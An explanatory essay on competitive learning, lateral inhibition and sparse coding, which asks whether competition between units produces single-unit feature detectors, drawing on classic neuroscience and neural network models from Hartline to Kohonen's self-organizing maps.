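# Competitive learning, lateral inhibition and sparse coding: do they show that sparsity ties features to single units?

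## Feature detectors, lateral inhibition and the argument from older models

A feature detector is a nerve cell, or a unit in an artificial neural network, that responds to one recognisable property of its input and to little else. The standard example is a cell that fires for a vertical edge at one place in the visual field. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers built small networks whose units learned to behave roughly this way without labelled examples, some responding to particular letters and others to bars or edges. These networks generally included some form of competition, in which activity in one unit lowered the activity of others or increased the penalty on it. One argument from these models is that competition turns single units into detectors, and that the units of large modern networks should be detectors for the same reason. Whether this follows depends partly on what it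 means for a unit to detect something.

### Units, features and directions

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. For any one input, each unit in a layer has a number called its activation, and the layer's state is the list of its units' activations. The state of a layer of 1,000 units is therefore a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one per unit. In the notation of Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, the axis of the i-th unit is $e_i$, the list with a 1 in the i-th place and 0 everywhere else.

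A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge at one place and angle. Many features seem to correspond to directions in a layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. When such a feature is present, the activations shift along its direction, and they shift further the stronger the feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the layer's state as a sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength. A feature is neuron-aligned if its direction lies along one unit's axis, so that $W_i$ has a single non-zero entry. Otherwise the feature is spread over several units.

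Two units are enough to show the difference. Suppose a layer represents two edges at one spot in an image. Let $a$ be the strength of a vertical edge, positive if the brighter side is on the left and negative if it is on the right. Let $b$ be the strength of a horizontal edge, positive if the brighter side is above. In the aligned code, unit 1 has activation $a$ and unit 2 has activation $b$. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that the activations become

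$$u_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Input | Aligned code (unit 1, unit 2) | Rotated code (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, brighter on the left | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Vertical edge, brighter on the right | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Horizontal edge, brighter above | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Horizontal edge, brighter below | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

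In the rotated code, both units respond to all four inputs with the same magnitude. A reading of 0.71 on unit 1 could equally come from a vertical edge brighter on the left or a horizontal edge brighter below. Neither unit alone detects a feature, but the pair keeps all the information, since $a = (u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (u_2-u_1)/\sqrt{2}$. A later layer that needs a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can compute it from $u_1$ and $u_2$ with different weights. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) makes the general point that an invertible linear transformation of a code preserves every linear association with a target output, though it may greatly change how sparse the code is.

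The rotated units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. Polysemanticity differs from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. This example has only two features in two dimensions, and they are still at right angles. In a glossary quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Neel Nanda draws the same distinction, noting that a layer can have a perfectly interpretable set of axes that are not its units.

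If only linear operations surround the layer, nothing in training favors either of the two codes. Elhage and colleagues explain that applying an invertible matrix $M$ to the activations and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow leaves the model's behavior unchanged. An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes this equivalence. ReLU, for instance, sets negative activations to zero, so rotating before it and rotating after it give different results. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and that this makes it sensible to ask whether features line up with units but does not guarantee that they do. Competition between units may also remove the equivalence. For example, a rule that silences all but the most active unit treats (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) differently, although the two points are equally far from zero.

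### Local, sparse and dense codes

Discussions of competition often depend on how many units are active at once. In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) starts with units that are either on or off and defines the activity ratio of a code as the fraction of units that are on at any one time. In a local code, each item has its own unit and all the others stay off, just as each character has its own key on a computer keyboard. In a dense code, about half of the units are on for an average item, as in ASCII, the binary code computers use for characters. Sparse codes lie between the two, with few units on but usually more than one.

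With 100 units, a local code can represent 100 items, a code with exactly five active units about 75 million, and a dense code about $10^{30}$. Földiák regards most of the dense code's capacity as wasted, because no animal will ever meet so many patterns. Dense patterns also overlap heavily, so learning about one tends to disturb what the network has learned about others. A local code avoids all interference and allows learning in a single trial, but nothing learned about one item carries over to another. Sparse codes overlap enough to allow some generalisation, and an associative memory can store far more sparse patterns than dense ones.

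Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what one counts as an item. *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* (Spratling and Johnson, 2004) describes a network with one unit for each letter of the alphabet. The same network appears to use a local code when it is shown one letter, because one unit responds, and a distributed code when it is shown several letters, because several units respond.

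### Sparse codes, selective units and aligned features

The letter network is a reason not to treat a sparse code, a selective unit and a neuron-aligned feature as the same thing. Sparseness describes how many units respond to a single input, while selectivity describes how many inputs a single unit responds to. Foldiak and Endres note that some researchers call these "population sparseness" and "lifetime sparseness". For on-off units, average sparseness across inputs equals average selectivity across units, because both count the active entries in the same table of units against inputs. But these averages can mislead. In an example from Foldiak and Endres, units whose activities are perfectly correlated may each be silent for almost every input, and so count as highly selective, but they all fire whenever one does.

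Alignment concerns the direction of a feature relative to the axes, and neither statistic measures it. Földiák considered a code that assigns each item a few random units from a large pool. Such a code can be very sparse, with each unit responding to only a small share of the items, but the items that share a unit have nothing in common. A second code could be exactly as sparse while each of its units stood for a meaningful property of the items. Földiák thought this difference much more significant than sparseness itself, since only the code with meaningful units shows how two items are alike or lets a system generalise sensibly to a new one.

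There are other cases where one of these properties occurs without another. A page that contains the whole alphabet activates every unit of the letter network, so the response is not sparse, although each letter still has its own axis. If two duplicate units respond only to vertical edges, both are selective, but the feature's direction lies halfway between their axes. A unit is a single-unit feature detector in the strict sense only if a feature lies along its axis and no other feature has much weight on it.

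A preference for sparse codes can still favour alignment, but which feature it ties to a unit depends on what tends to occur together in the input. If the two edges occur one at a time, the aligned code uses one unit per input and the rotated code uses two, so the aligned code is sparser. If the edges always appear together and at equal strength, as at the corner of a bright square, the aligned code gives (1, 1) and the rotated code gives (0, 1.41). The rotated code is then sparser, and its second unit stands for the corner.

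### The horseshoe crab and the cat

The best-known physiological source for the idea of competition between neurons is the eye of the horseshoe crab, *Limulus*. Each of the eye's coarse facets has its own receptor unit and its own fibre in the optic nerve. H. Keffer Hartline at first thought the receptors were independent. *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (Hartline, 1967) recounts how he then noticed that stray lights in the laboratory often slowed the firing of the receptor he was recording from. The light was falling more directly on neighbouring receptors, which were inhibiting that one. This suppression of units by other units in the same layer is called lateral inhibition.

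Hartline and his colleague Floyd Ratliff measured the effect in pairs of receptors. In one recording the two receptors, each lit alone, fired 53 and 46 impulses in 1.5 seconds. Lit together, they fired 43 and 35. Each lost about one impulse for every three or four that the other fired. For a larger group the relation becomes a set of simultaneous equations, one for each receptor $p$:

$$r_p = e_p - \sum_{j \neq p} K_{p,j}\,(r_j - r^0_{p,j}).$$

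Here $e_p$ is the rate at which the receptor would fire without inhibition, $r_p$ is its actual rate, and $K_{p,j}$ is the strength with which receptor $j$ inhibits it. If $j$ fires below the threshold rate $r^0_{p,j}$, its term drops out. One has to solve the equations together because inhibition depends on the neighbour's output, which is itself inhibited. Inhibition generally weakens with distance.

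Lateral inhibition in the *Limulus* eye increases contrast because brightly lit receptors suppress their dim neighbours more than the dim ones suppress them. The difference is greatest at edges. Ratliff and Hartline demonstrated this by moving a pattern with a gradual change from light to dark across the eye. When they masked every other receptor, the response of the one under study followed the gradient accurately. When they removed the mask, its response showed a peak and a dip at the places where a human observer sees illusory bright and dark bands. But no receptor became an edge detector. Each still responded to light at its own facet, and the equations for the inhibition contain no learning. The inhibition sharpened a code in which anatomy had already determined where each receptor responded to light.

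In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to a different pattern in space and time. Barlow (1969) called this "feature extraction" in *Pattern recognition and the responses of sensory neurons*, and recalled that neither he nor Hartline had believed much of it at first.

That same year Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, reported on single cells in V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. One cell fired strongly when a narrow vertical slit of light fell on its receptive field, the region of the retina where light could influence its firing, but not at all when the slit was horizontal. Light on a central area of the field excited the cell, and light on the flanks suppressed it. The vertical slit lay along the excitatory area, while the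 horizontal slit covered a small part of that area and more of the flanks, so the effects cancelled. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, reported a larger survey of 303 cortical cells from 40 cats and classed 233 as "simple" cells, with separate excitatory and inhibitory regions of this sort. For those with a narrow central strip, turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it.

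These recordings established that single neurons can be selective for an oriented edge or bar, but not that competition between cortical neurons causes this selectivity. Hubel and Wiesel used "inhibition" only to describe the effect of light on firing, and warned that the suppression might equally come from a loss of excitation.

### Barlow's economy of impulses

The physiologist Horace Barlow offered a reason why a nervous system might contain such cells. *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (Barlow, 1961) proposed that each relay in a sensory pathway recodes its messages to reduce their redundancy, the fraction of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused, while losing little information. Under his simplifying assumptions, this amounts to using fewer nerve impulses, because the relay represents common inputs with few impulses and rare inputs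 with more.

His smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Both inputs are usually silent, and B almost never fires without A. The reversible code that uses the fewest impulses assigns silence to the most common input (neither fires) and impulses on both output fibres to the rarest (B alone). One output fibre then fires exactly when A and B differ, and the other copies B. Suppose that in 1,000 moments neither input fires 900 times, both fire 70 times, A fires alone 25 times and B fires alone 5 times. The input fibres then carry 170 impulses and the output fibres 105, with no loss of information. Minimising impulses is enough here to make one output fibre signal a relation between the inputs that neither input fibre signals by itself.

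Barlow expected repeated recoding of this kind to lead to a state in which a single impulse corresponds to a complex feature of the input. He also speculated, "for entertainment only", that at the highest level perhaps one neuron out of a million might be active at any instant. The recoding is meant to save impulses, counted fibre by fibre, and a rotation does not preserve that count. The hypothesis therefore already favours some axes over others. It does not guarantee that the axes requiring the fewest impulses will match anything a person would call a feature, and they may represent something like "A and B differ".

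In *Single units and sensation* (1972), Barlow went further and proposed a neuron doctrine for perception. It holds that an animal's perceptions correspond to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word names. The patterns that should have their own neurons are "suspicious coincidences", a phrase Földiák cites from Barlow for combinations of features that occur together too often to be due to chance.

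### The argument in three premises

Many learning models combined competition with Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when both its ends are active together. A unit that responded to a pattern became more responsive to it, while competition kept the other units from learning the same pattern. Spratling and Johnson place Christoph von der Malsburg's 1973 model of visual cortex in this family, along with the networks of David Rumelhart and David Zipser, Teuvo Kohonen, and Földiák. In some of these models only the strongest unit stays active, and in others the units inhibit one another through connections of graded strength. Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 model of natural images penalized activity instead.

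The inference from these models to present-day networks has three premises:

1. Older models with competition between units learned units that each detected one feature.
2. The competition is what tied those features to single units.
3. Whatever tied them there also operates in deep networks trained on a task, such as classifying images or predicting text.

If all three premises hold, the units of a modern network should largely be single-unit feature detectors. Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The first depends on what the units in each model responded to, and a unit that responds to a whole class of similar images does not necessarily detect a part that those images share with others. The premise about competition is a causal claim. The models also had thresholds, restrictions on the sign of activations, particular learning rules and carefully chosen inputs, any of which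 might have helped align features with single units. Separating these effects requires comparisons that remove the competition and leave the rest in place, or keep the competition and change something else.

The last premise applies the old results to present-day networks, and interpretability researchers have built on a version of it. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) list lateral inhibition among the properties that could plausibly reduce polysemanticity in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and they designed an activation function to supply it. They changed the architecture because many units in standard transformers respond to several unrelated features and nobody had designed the layers in question to prevent that, which is evidence against the premise in its simplest form.

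## Winner-take-all competitive learning

Von der Malsburg's model of visual cortex was one of the first networks in which competing units learned to respond to orientation. At the time, the only published explanation for the orientation-selective cells of V1 was that genes determine their wiring. Von der Malsburg pointed out in *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex* (1973) that this would require an immense amount of genetic information. The genetic explanation also fitted poorly with experiments in which early visual experience changed what cortical cells in kittens responded to. In his model, the connections start out random and the cells become orientation-selective through learning.

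The input comes from a "retina" of 19 fibres. The cortex is a flat sheet of 338 cells, half of them excitatory and half inhibitory, and every fibre connects to all 169 excitatory cells. Each of the nine stimuli is a bar of light at a different orientation and activates seven fibres. Within the sheet, an active excitatory cell excites its immediate neighbours. It also excites nearby inhibitory cells, which suppress excitatory cells slightly further away. The connections within the sheet are fixed, so learning changes only the connections from the fibres.

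The learning rule is Hebbian. If fibre $i$ has activity $A_i$ and cell $k$ responds with strength $E_k$, the connection between them grows by

$$\Delta s_{ik} = h\,A_i\,E_k,$$

where $h$ is a small constant. The model then rescales all 19 connections into the cell so that their sum stays the same. A connection can therefore grow only at the expense of the cell's other connections. Von der Malsburg counted how many of the 169 excitatory cells responded to a single range of neighbouring orientations before and after learning, where one round of learning presents each bar once:

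| | No response | One range of orientations | Several separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 12 | 87 | 70 |
| After 20 rounds | 43 | 118 | 8 |
| After 100 rounds | 21 | 147 | 1 |

About half of the cells already had a single preferred range before any learning. Neighbouring bars share many fibres, so a cell whose random connections favour one bar tends to respond to the next one too. Learning raised the proportion to 87% and made the cells' responses fall off more steeply at the edges of their ranges. But after 100 rounds only eight cells responded to just one bar, and the largest group, 64 cells, responded to three neighbouring bars out of the nine.

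To see what inhibition contributed, von der Malsburg compared each trained cell's response with the excitation it received. Inhibition narrowed the tuning a little, and in 20 cells it suppressed a second range of orientations. He concluded that inhibition played an essential part even though it was uniform across the sheet and fixed during learning. But the cells had learned with inhibition present, so the comparison does not show what they would have learned without it. Testing this in the model would be difficult because its mutually exciting cells would become unstable without inhibition.

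The cells also receive no information about geometry. Every fibre reaches every cell, so rearranging the fibres on the retina would not affect learning. Von der Malsburg emphasised that the important property of the bars is their overlap, the number of fibres they share. When he tested the trained network on 45 unfamiliar patterns, it responded more weakly to those that overlapped less with the trained bars.

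### From mutual inhibition to a single winner

In von der Malsburg's sheet, several clusters of cells fire for each bar. Many later models allowed only one unit in a group to respond. Mutual inhibition can produce this result, but only under certain conditions, which Stephen Grossberg worked out in 1973. Grossberg (1993), in *Self-Organizing Neural Networks for Stable Control of Autonomous Behavior*, reviews the analysis. In the simplest case each unit excites itself and inhibits all the others. Once the external input has ended, the activity $x_i$ of unit $i$ changes according to

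$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -Ax_i + (B - x_i)\,f(x_i) - x_i\sum_{k\neq i} f(x_k).$$

Here $A$ is the rate at which activity decays, $B$ is its upper limit, and $f$ determines how strong a signal a unit sends at a given level of activity. Let $X_i$ be the unit's share of the total activity, and let $g(x) = f(x)/x$. The equation then implies

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = B\,X_i\Big(g(x_i) - \sum_k X_k\,g(x_k)\Big),$$

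so a unit's share grows whenever its value of $g$ is above the weighted average. If signals are proportional to activity, $g$ is the same for every unit and the shares never change. If signals grow faster than activity, as with $f(x) = x^2$, the most active unit has the largest $g$, and its share grows until it is the only one left. If they grow more slowly than activity, the shares even out. An S-shaped $f$ increases the contrast between units without necessarily leaving a single winner. Lateral inhibition by itself therefore does not determine how many units stay active.

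In 1976 Grossberg combined a competitive layer of this kind with Hebbian learning and proved that each pattern eventually gets a permanent winner if the patterns are sparse enough or there are enough units. Otherwise, learning one pattern can change which unit responds to another, and these changes may continue indefinitely.

### Rumelhart and Zipser's learning rule

Rumelhart and Zipser studied a deliberately simple version of these models in 1985. They were more interested in feature detectors than in classifying patterns, so their experiments are an unusually direct test of what a unit learns to detect through competition.

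Their network has a layer of input lines, each on or off, and one or more layers of units above it. Each layer of units consists of separate pools. All the units in a pool receive input from the same lines through positive weights, and each unit's weights sum to 1. A unit's input is the sum of its weights on the lines that are on. The unit with the largest input in its pool has activation 1, and the others have activation 0.

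Only the winner learns. It gives up a fraction $g$ of the weight on every line, and divides the weight it has given up equally among the active lines. For unit $j$ and pattern $k$, the change in the weight from line $i$ is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \begin{cases} g\left(\dfrac{c_{ik}}{n_k} - w_{ij}\right) & \text{if } j \text{ wins,}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c_{ik}$ is 1 if line $i$ is active in the pattern and 0 if it is not, and $n_k$ is the number of active lines. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.25 on each of four lines and wins on a pattern that activates the first two. With $g = 0.2$ every weight first drops to 0.2. The unit then adds 0.1 to each active line, which gives weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. It will now respond more strongly to the same pattern and less strongly to one that activates the other two lines.

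The fixed total matters as much as the competition. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt tried to get a perceptron, an early learning network, to sort patterns into two classes without a teacher. His first rule strengthened the connections active in one class and weakened those active in the other, with no limit on the weights, and eventually every pattern ended up in the same class. When he added a rule that shrank all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase, an even division became stable.

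Rumelhart and Zipser also worked out what the weights converge to. Let $p_k$ be the probability of pattern $k$, and let $v_{jk}$ be 1 if unit $j$ wins on it and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium the average change in each weight is zero:

$$\sum_k p_k\,v_{jk}\left(\frac{c_{ik}}{n_k} - w_{ij}\right) = 0.$$

If every pattern has the same number $n$ of active lines, this gives

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\,P(\text{line } i \text{ is active} \mid \text{unit } j \text{ wins}).$$

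A unit's weights are a scaled average of the patterns it wins. Its input from any pattern is the average overlap between that pattern and the ones it wins, as a fraction of their active lines. A unit therefore responds most strongly to patterns that share many active lines with the patterns it wins. Many divisions of the patterns can satisfy these equations. Rumelhart and Zipser argued that the network spends most of its time in the most stable ones, where the winner's input exceeds the others' by the widest margin. In these divisions, patterns overlap heavily within each group and little between groups.

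### Pairs of points on a grid

The simplest patterns that can overlap have two active input lines each. Rumelhart and Zipser labelled 16 input lines as the points of a 4 × 4 grid and trained a pool of two units only on the 24 pairs of adjacent points. After 400 presentations, each unit responded to the pairs in one half of the grid. The border between the halves was usually vertical or horizontal, and rarely diagonal.

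The network has no information about the grid except which lines are active together. For patterns like these, Rumelhart and Zipser showed that the most stable division minimises

$$\sum_j \frac{B_j}{N_j},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of pairs on which unit $j$ wins, and $B_j$ counts the cases in which it wins on one pair but loses on another that overlaps it. With two units, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal because the units share a border. The sum is then smallest when the border is short and the two units win equally often. The derivation assumes that every pair overlaps the same number of others, which is not quite true at the edges of the grid.

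With four units, the regions were smaller. After 4,000 presentations, three units each responded to one compact square region, and the fourth responded to two separate regions. This division was fairly stable, though not the best possible. In a three-dimensional grid, two units divided the space along a plane. The category "left half of the grid", which a unit in these experiments could be said to detect, exists only because the pool had two units.

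### Letters and words

Rumelhart and Zipser next presented letters as patterns of points on a 7 × 14 grid with room for two letters side by side. They varied both the letters and the number of units:

| Patterns presented | Units in the pool | What the units came to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 2 | A or B in one position |
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 4 | One whole pair each |
| AA, AB, AC, AD, BA, BB, BC, BD | 2 | A or B in the first position |
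| AA, AB, AC, AD, BA, BB, BC, BD | 4 | A, B, C or D in the second position |
| A, B, S, E | 2 | A and E, or B and S |

In the first experiment, one unit responded to AA and AB and the other to BA and BB. On other runs the units divided the pairs by their second letter instead. Four units trained on the same pairs became what Rumelhart and Zipser called word detectors, each responding to one pair.

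The equilibrium formula explains why a unit can detect the first letter even though many of its weights are on the second. If a unit wins on AA and AB, the first letter is always A when it wins, so the lines of that A get full weight. The second letter is A half the time and B half the time, so lines that belong to only one of these letters get half as much weight as lines they share. The unit therefore gets about the same input from either second letter, and only the first letter affects whether it wins.

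The two experiments on AA, AB, BA and BB use the same inhibition, learning rule and patterns, and differ only in the number of units in the pool. With two units, "A in the first position" can be a neuron-aligned feature, since one unit is active exactly when it is true. With four units, the same feature is spread over the AA unit and the AB unit, and a later layer has to add their activations to recover it. Competition gives each unit something to respond to in both cases, but it does not determine whether the unit responds to a letter or a pair of letters.

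In the experiment with eight pairs, a pool of two units divided the pairs by the letter that had two possible values, and a pool of four units divided them by the letter that had four.

Overlap affected how two units grouped the single letters A, B, S and E. In Rumelhart and Zipser's typeface, A resembled E and B resembled S, and each unit learned one of these pairs. Its weights were largest on the points that its two letters shared, so it responded to part of a letter. Rumelhart and Zipser overrode this grouping by adding a second letter as a cue. They presented AA, BA, SB and EB, and one unit learned AA and BA while the other learned SB and EB. When they later removed the second letter, the units still grouped A with B and S with E.

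### Horizontal and vertical lines

Overlap can also lead a pool to learn groups that a person would not recognise. Rumelhart and Zipser presented the six horizontal and six vertical lines of a 6 × 6 grid, hoping the units would learn something useful for telling the two orientations apart. But in a pool of two, each unit learned to respond to three horizontal and three vertical lines, so its response gave no information about a line's orientation.

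Two different horizontal lines have no points in common, while every horizontal line crosses every vertical line at one point. In terms of overlap, a horizontal line therefore resembles each vertical line more than it resembles any other horizontal one. The formula for a unit's input shows how this affects the competition. Suppose one unit wins on all six horizontal lines and the other on all six vertical lines. For a given horizontal line, the first unit's average overlap is

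$$\frac{1 + 5 \times 0}{6} = \frac{1}{6},$$

since the line overlaps completely with itself and not at all with the other five. The second unit's average is also 1/6, because the line overlaps each vertical line by 1/6. The units tie, so the division by orientation cannot sustain itself. If each unit has three lines of each orientation, the unit that has the line in its group gets an average overlap of

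$$\frac{1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{6}}{6} = \frac{1}{4},$$

while the other gets only 1/12. The mixed division is therefore stable.

Rumelhart and Zipser then doubled the width of the grid and used the left half as a teaching input. One fixed horizontal line appeared on the left with every horizontal line on the right, and one fixed vertical line with every vertical line. A pool of two units now separated the orientations, but only by using the left half. Its weights on the right half were uniform, which is the tie just described, and the units responded at random when the teaching input was absent.

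A pool of four units did better. Two units each learned three of the vertical lines, and the other two each learned three of the horizontal lines. The units kept these groupings after the teaching input was removed. On the right half of the grid, a vertical line now gives the unit that learned it twice as much input as it gives either horizontal-line unit.

No single unit in this pool detects "vertical", so Rumelhart and Zipser added another layer. Two pools of four units fed a final pool of two. The pools of four usually divided the lines differently, so two vertical lines that activated different units in one pool might activate the same unit in the other. The vertical lines therefore produced overlapping patterns of activity in the middle layer, as did the horizontal lines, but no middle unit responded to both a vertical and a horizontal line. One unit in the final pool learned to respond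 to every vertical line and the other to every horizontal line, and they continued to do so without the teaching input. All of these experiments used competition, but a unit for vertical lines appeared only once Rumelhart and Zipser had also supplied an informative cue, suitable pool sizes and a second stage of learning.

### Units that never win

A unit that learns only when it wins may never learn. In the letter experiments, many grid points were never active, and a unit whose initial weights happened to lie mostly on those points could lose every competition. The other units would then divide all the patterns among themselves.

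Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies for units that never win. In the first, called leaky learning, losing units also shift their weights towards the current pattern, but at a learning rate about ten times smaller than the winner's. A unit that always loses therefore drifts slowly towards the patterns that occur, until it begins to win on some of them. In the second, each unit lowers its threshold when it loses and raises it when it wins, so a persistent loser eventually becomes sensitive enough to win. The two methods gave similar results.

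Mozer, in *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning*, regarded leaky learning as unprincipled and proposed a penalty for unequal numbers of wins. The penalty fades to zero during training, so that it helps the units get started without affecting the final solution.

Von der Malsburg's model also had silent cells, but excitation from neighbouring cells could help them start learning. The number of silent cells rose from 12 to 43 in the first 20 rounds of learning and then fell to 21. One cell he followed in detail had not responded to any bar by round 20. Its neighbours in the sheet later excited it enough that it fired occasionally, and it then rapidly developed a sharp preference of its own. Kohonen later built a learning rule around this kind of cooperation between neighbours.

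All these remedies work against the strict rule that only the strongest unit learns. They help determine how many units take part and therefore how finely the pool divides its input. Whether a detector forms may depend on them as much as on inhibition.

### Groups of inputs and factors that combine

The winner's learning rule can be pictured geometrically. Each pattern and each unit's weights are points in a space with one axis per input line. In the tutorial chapter *Competitive Learning*, the unit nearest to a pattern wins and moves a fraction of the way towards it. If the patterns form distinct groups and there are as many units as groups, each unit should end up near the centre of one group. This picture is only approximate for Rumelhart and Zipser's rule, because each unit's weights have a constant sum but not a constant length.

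Mozer uses a version in which the picture is exact. The unit whose weight vector $w_i$ is closest to the input $x$ wins, and its weights change by $\epsilon(x - w_i)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. This reduces the total squared distance between the inputs and their nearest weight vectors,

$$E = \sum_x \min_i \lVert x - w_i\rVert^2,$$

which is also the quantity that k-means, a standard clustering method in statistics, minimises. At the optimum each unit's weight vector is the mean of the inputs it wins.

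This mean may not match any input the network has received. Grossberg had noted in 1976 that the units in his model respond to the average of a set of patterns even if that average has never appeared. A winning unit thus signals that the input belongs to a group, whose members may share one obvious property or several, or be linked only by a chain of partial overlaps.

*Competitive Learning* illustrates this with data on 27 fictional gang members, each with five attributes, including gang, age and occupation. In a pool of two, one unit usually puts about 20% of its weight on "Jet" and none on "Shark", while the other does the opposite. Since every person has five active lines, a weight of 20% corresponds to a probability of one under the equilibrium formula, so everyone in the first unit's group is a Jet. But that unit also favours people in their twenties, and the other favours people in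 their thirties, because the gangs differ in age. The units have learned two typical gang members, and their weights represent more than gang membership, though that is the clearest difference between them.

A feature such as an edge or a letter can usually combine with other features. The first letter of a word can change while the second stays the same. A pool with one winner uses a local code, so it needs a unit for every combination it must distinguish. A single pool needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ units to represent every combination of ten independent yes-or-no properties. Ten pools of two could do the same with 20 units, if each pool learned a different property. Rumelhart and Zipser pointed out that their rule doesn't guarantee this, and suggested adding some form of repulsion between pools.

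Adding units to a pool can also be necessary for stability. Most of Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments had far more patterns than units, a case where Grossberg's 1976 proof does not guarantee stable learning. Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, objected that all the models they described were of a type whose learning he had already shown to be unstable over time. To fix this, he added learned feedback from the winning unit to the input layer.

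Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, explain how these signals work. The winner sends back a template of the patterns it has learned, which the network compares with the current input. If they match well enough, the winner learns. Otherwise, the network silences that unit and tries another, recruiting an unused unit if no existing group fits. A parameter called vigilance sets how close the match must be, and higher vigilance produces narrower groups. This matching makes learning stable, but each unit still represents a group of patterns, whose breadth now depends on vigilance as well as on the number of units.

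### Mozer's iterated competition

In 1990 Mozer found a way for several pools to learn different properties of the same input. The first pool learns as usual. The network then subtracts the winner's weight vector from the input and passes the remainder to a second pool, which learns in the same way, and the process can repeat with further pools. The sum of the winning weight vectors from all the pools approximates the original input.

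His example has four inputs at the corners of a rectangle: (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). The first pool has two units, which learn the weight vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so one responds to the two left corners and the other to the two right corners. Subtracting the winner's weights from the input leaves (0, −0.5) or (0, 0.5). This removes the difference between left and right, so the two units in the second pool learn to distinguish bottom from top. Each corner then activates one unit in each pool, and each unit responds to one property of the input regardless of the other.

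Mozer tested the method on 8 × 8 patches of a photograph, using 80 successive pools of two units. He compared it with an earlier network, by Garrison Cottrell, Paul Munro and Zipser, that compressed the same photograph through a narrow hidden layer. At 0.75 bits per pixel, his method had a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.146, against 1.746 for the earlier network. Mozer attributed the improvement to his units learning a discrete code from the start, whereas the earlier network learned continuous activations and rounded them afterwards. He also discovered that his method was almost identical to an existing data-compression technique, multistep vector quantization. The signal-to-noise ratio measures how well each method reconstructed the photograph, and a method can compress images well even if its individual units don't correspond to recognisable parts of them.

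In the rectangle example, the subtraction between Mozer's pools separates the units for left and right from those for top and bottom. Competition within each pool works as before. Whether the units detect sides or corners depends on the size of the first pool. If it had four units, each could learn one corner exactly. The remainder would then always be zero, so the second pool would have nothing to learn and no unit would stand for "left" or "top". Földiák's networks later allowed several units in one layer to be active together by learning the inhibition between them.

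## Kohonen maps and competition between groups of units

In von der Malsburg's sheet of cells, neighbours excited one another, so they tended to learn similar orientations. Kohonen (2013) recalls in *Essentials of the self-organizing map* that early models of this kind ordered their units only within small patches, with random jumps between patches. In 1981–82 he introduced a learning rule that can order a whole sheet. A single unit still wins each competition, but its neighbours learn along with it.

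### The self-organizing map

Each unit in a self-organizing map has a fixed place on a grid and a weight vector $w_i$. For each input $x$, the unit $c$ whose weight vector is closest to $x$ wins. Every unit then moves towards the input:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + h_{ci}\,(x - w_i), \qquad h_{ci} = \alpha\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ci}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $d_{ci}$ is the distance on the grid between unit $i$ and the winner, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. At first, grid distance is unrelated to what the units respond to. The weights can start out random, so adjacent units may prefer quite different inputs.

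Suppose ten units form a closed chain and learn the orientations of bars. Orientation repeats every 180 degrees, so the possible orientations form a circle, and each unit's weight can be a single angle on it. Partway through learning, a bar at 74° appears and unit 5 wins. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the preferences near the winner change as follows:

| Unit | Grid distance from winner | $h_{ci}$ | Preference before | After, with neighbours learning | After, if only the winner learns |
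|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.07 | 30° | 33° | 30° |
| 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 50° | 57° | 50° |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 70° | 72° | 72° |
| 6 | 1 | 0.30 | 160° | 134° | 160° |
| 7 | 2 | 0.07 | 110° | 108° | 110° |

Unit 6, which was out of order, moves furthest because each step is proportional to the gap between the unit's preference and the input. Over many bars, steps like this bring the preferences into order around the chain. Kohonen recommends starting with $\sigma$ at about half the diameter of the grid and reducing it over the first 1,000 steps or so, while the overall order develops. The weights then need perhaps ten times as many steps to settle.

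The last column of the table shows what happens when the neighbourhood shrinks to one unit. Then $h_{ci}$ is zero for every unit except the winner, and the formula becomes the winner-take-all rule that Mozer used. The same is true of the final state. If unit $j$ wins on $n_j$ inputs whose mean is $\bar{x}_j$, the weights settle at

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j n_j\,h_{ji}\,\bar{x}_j}{\sum_j n_j\,h_{ji}}.$$

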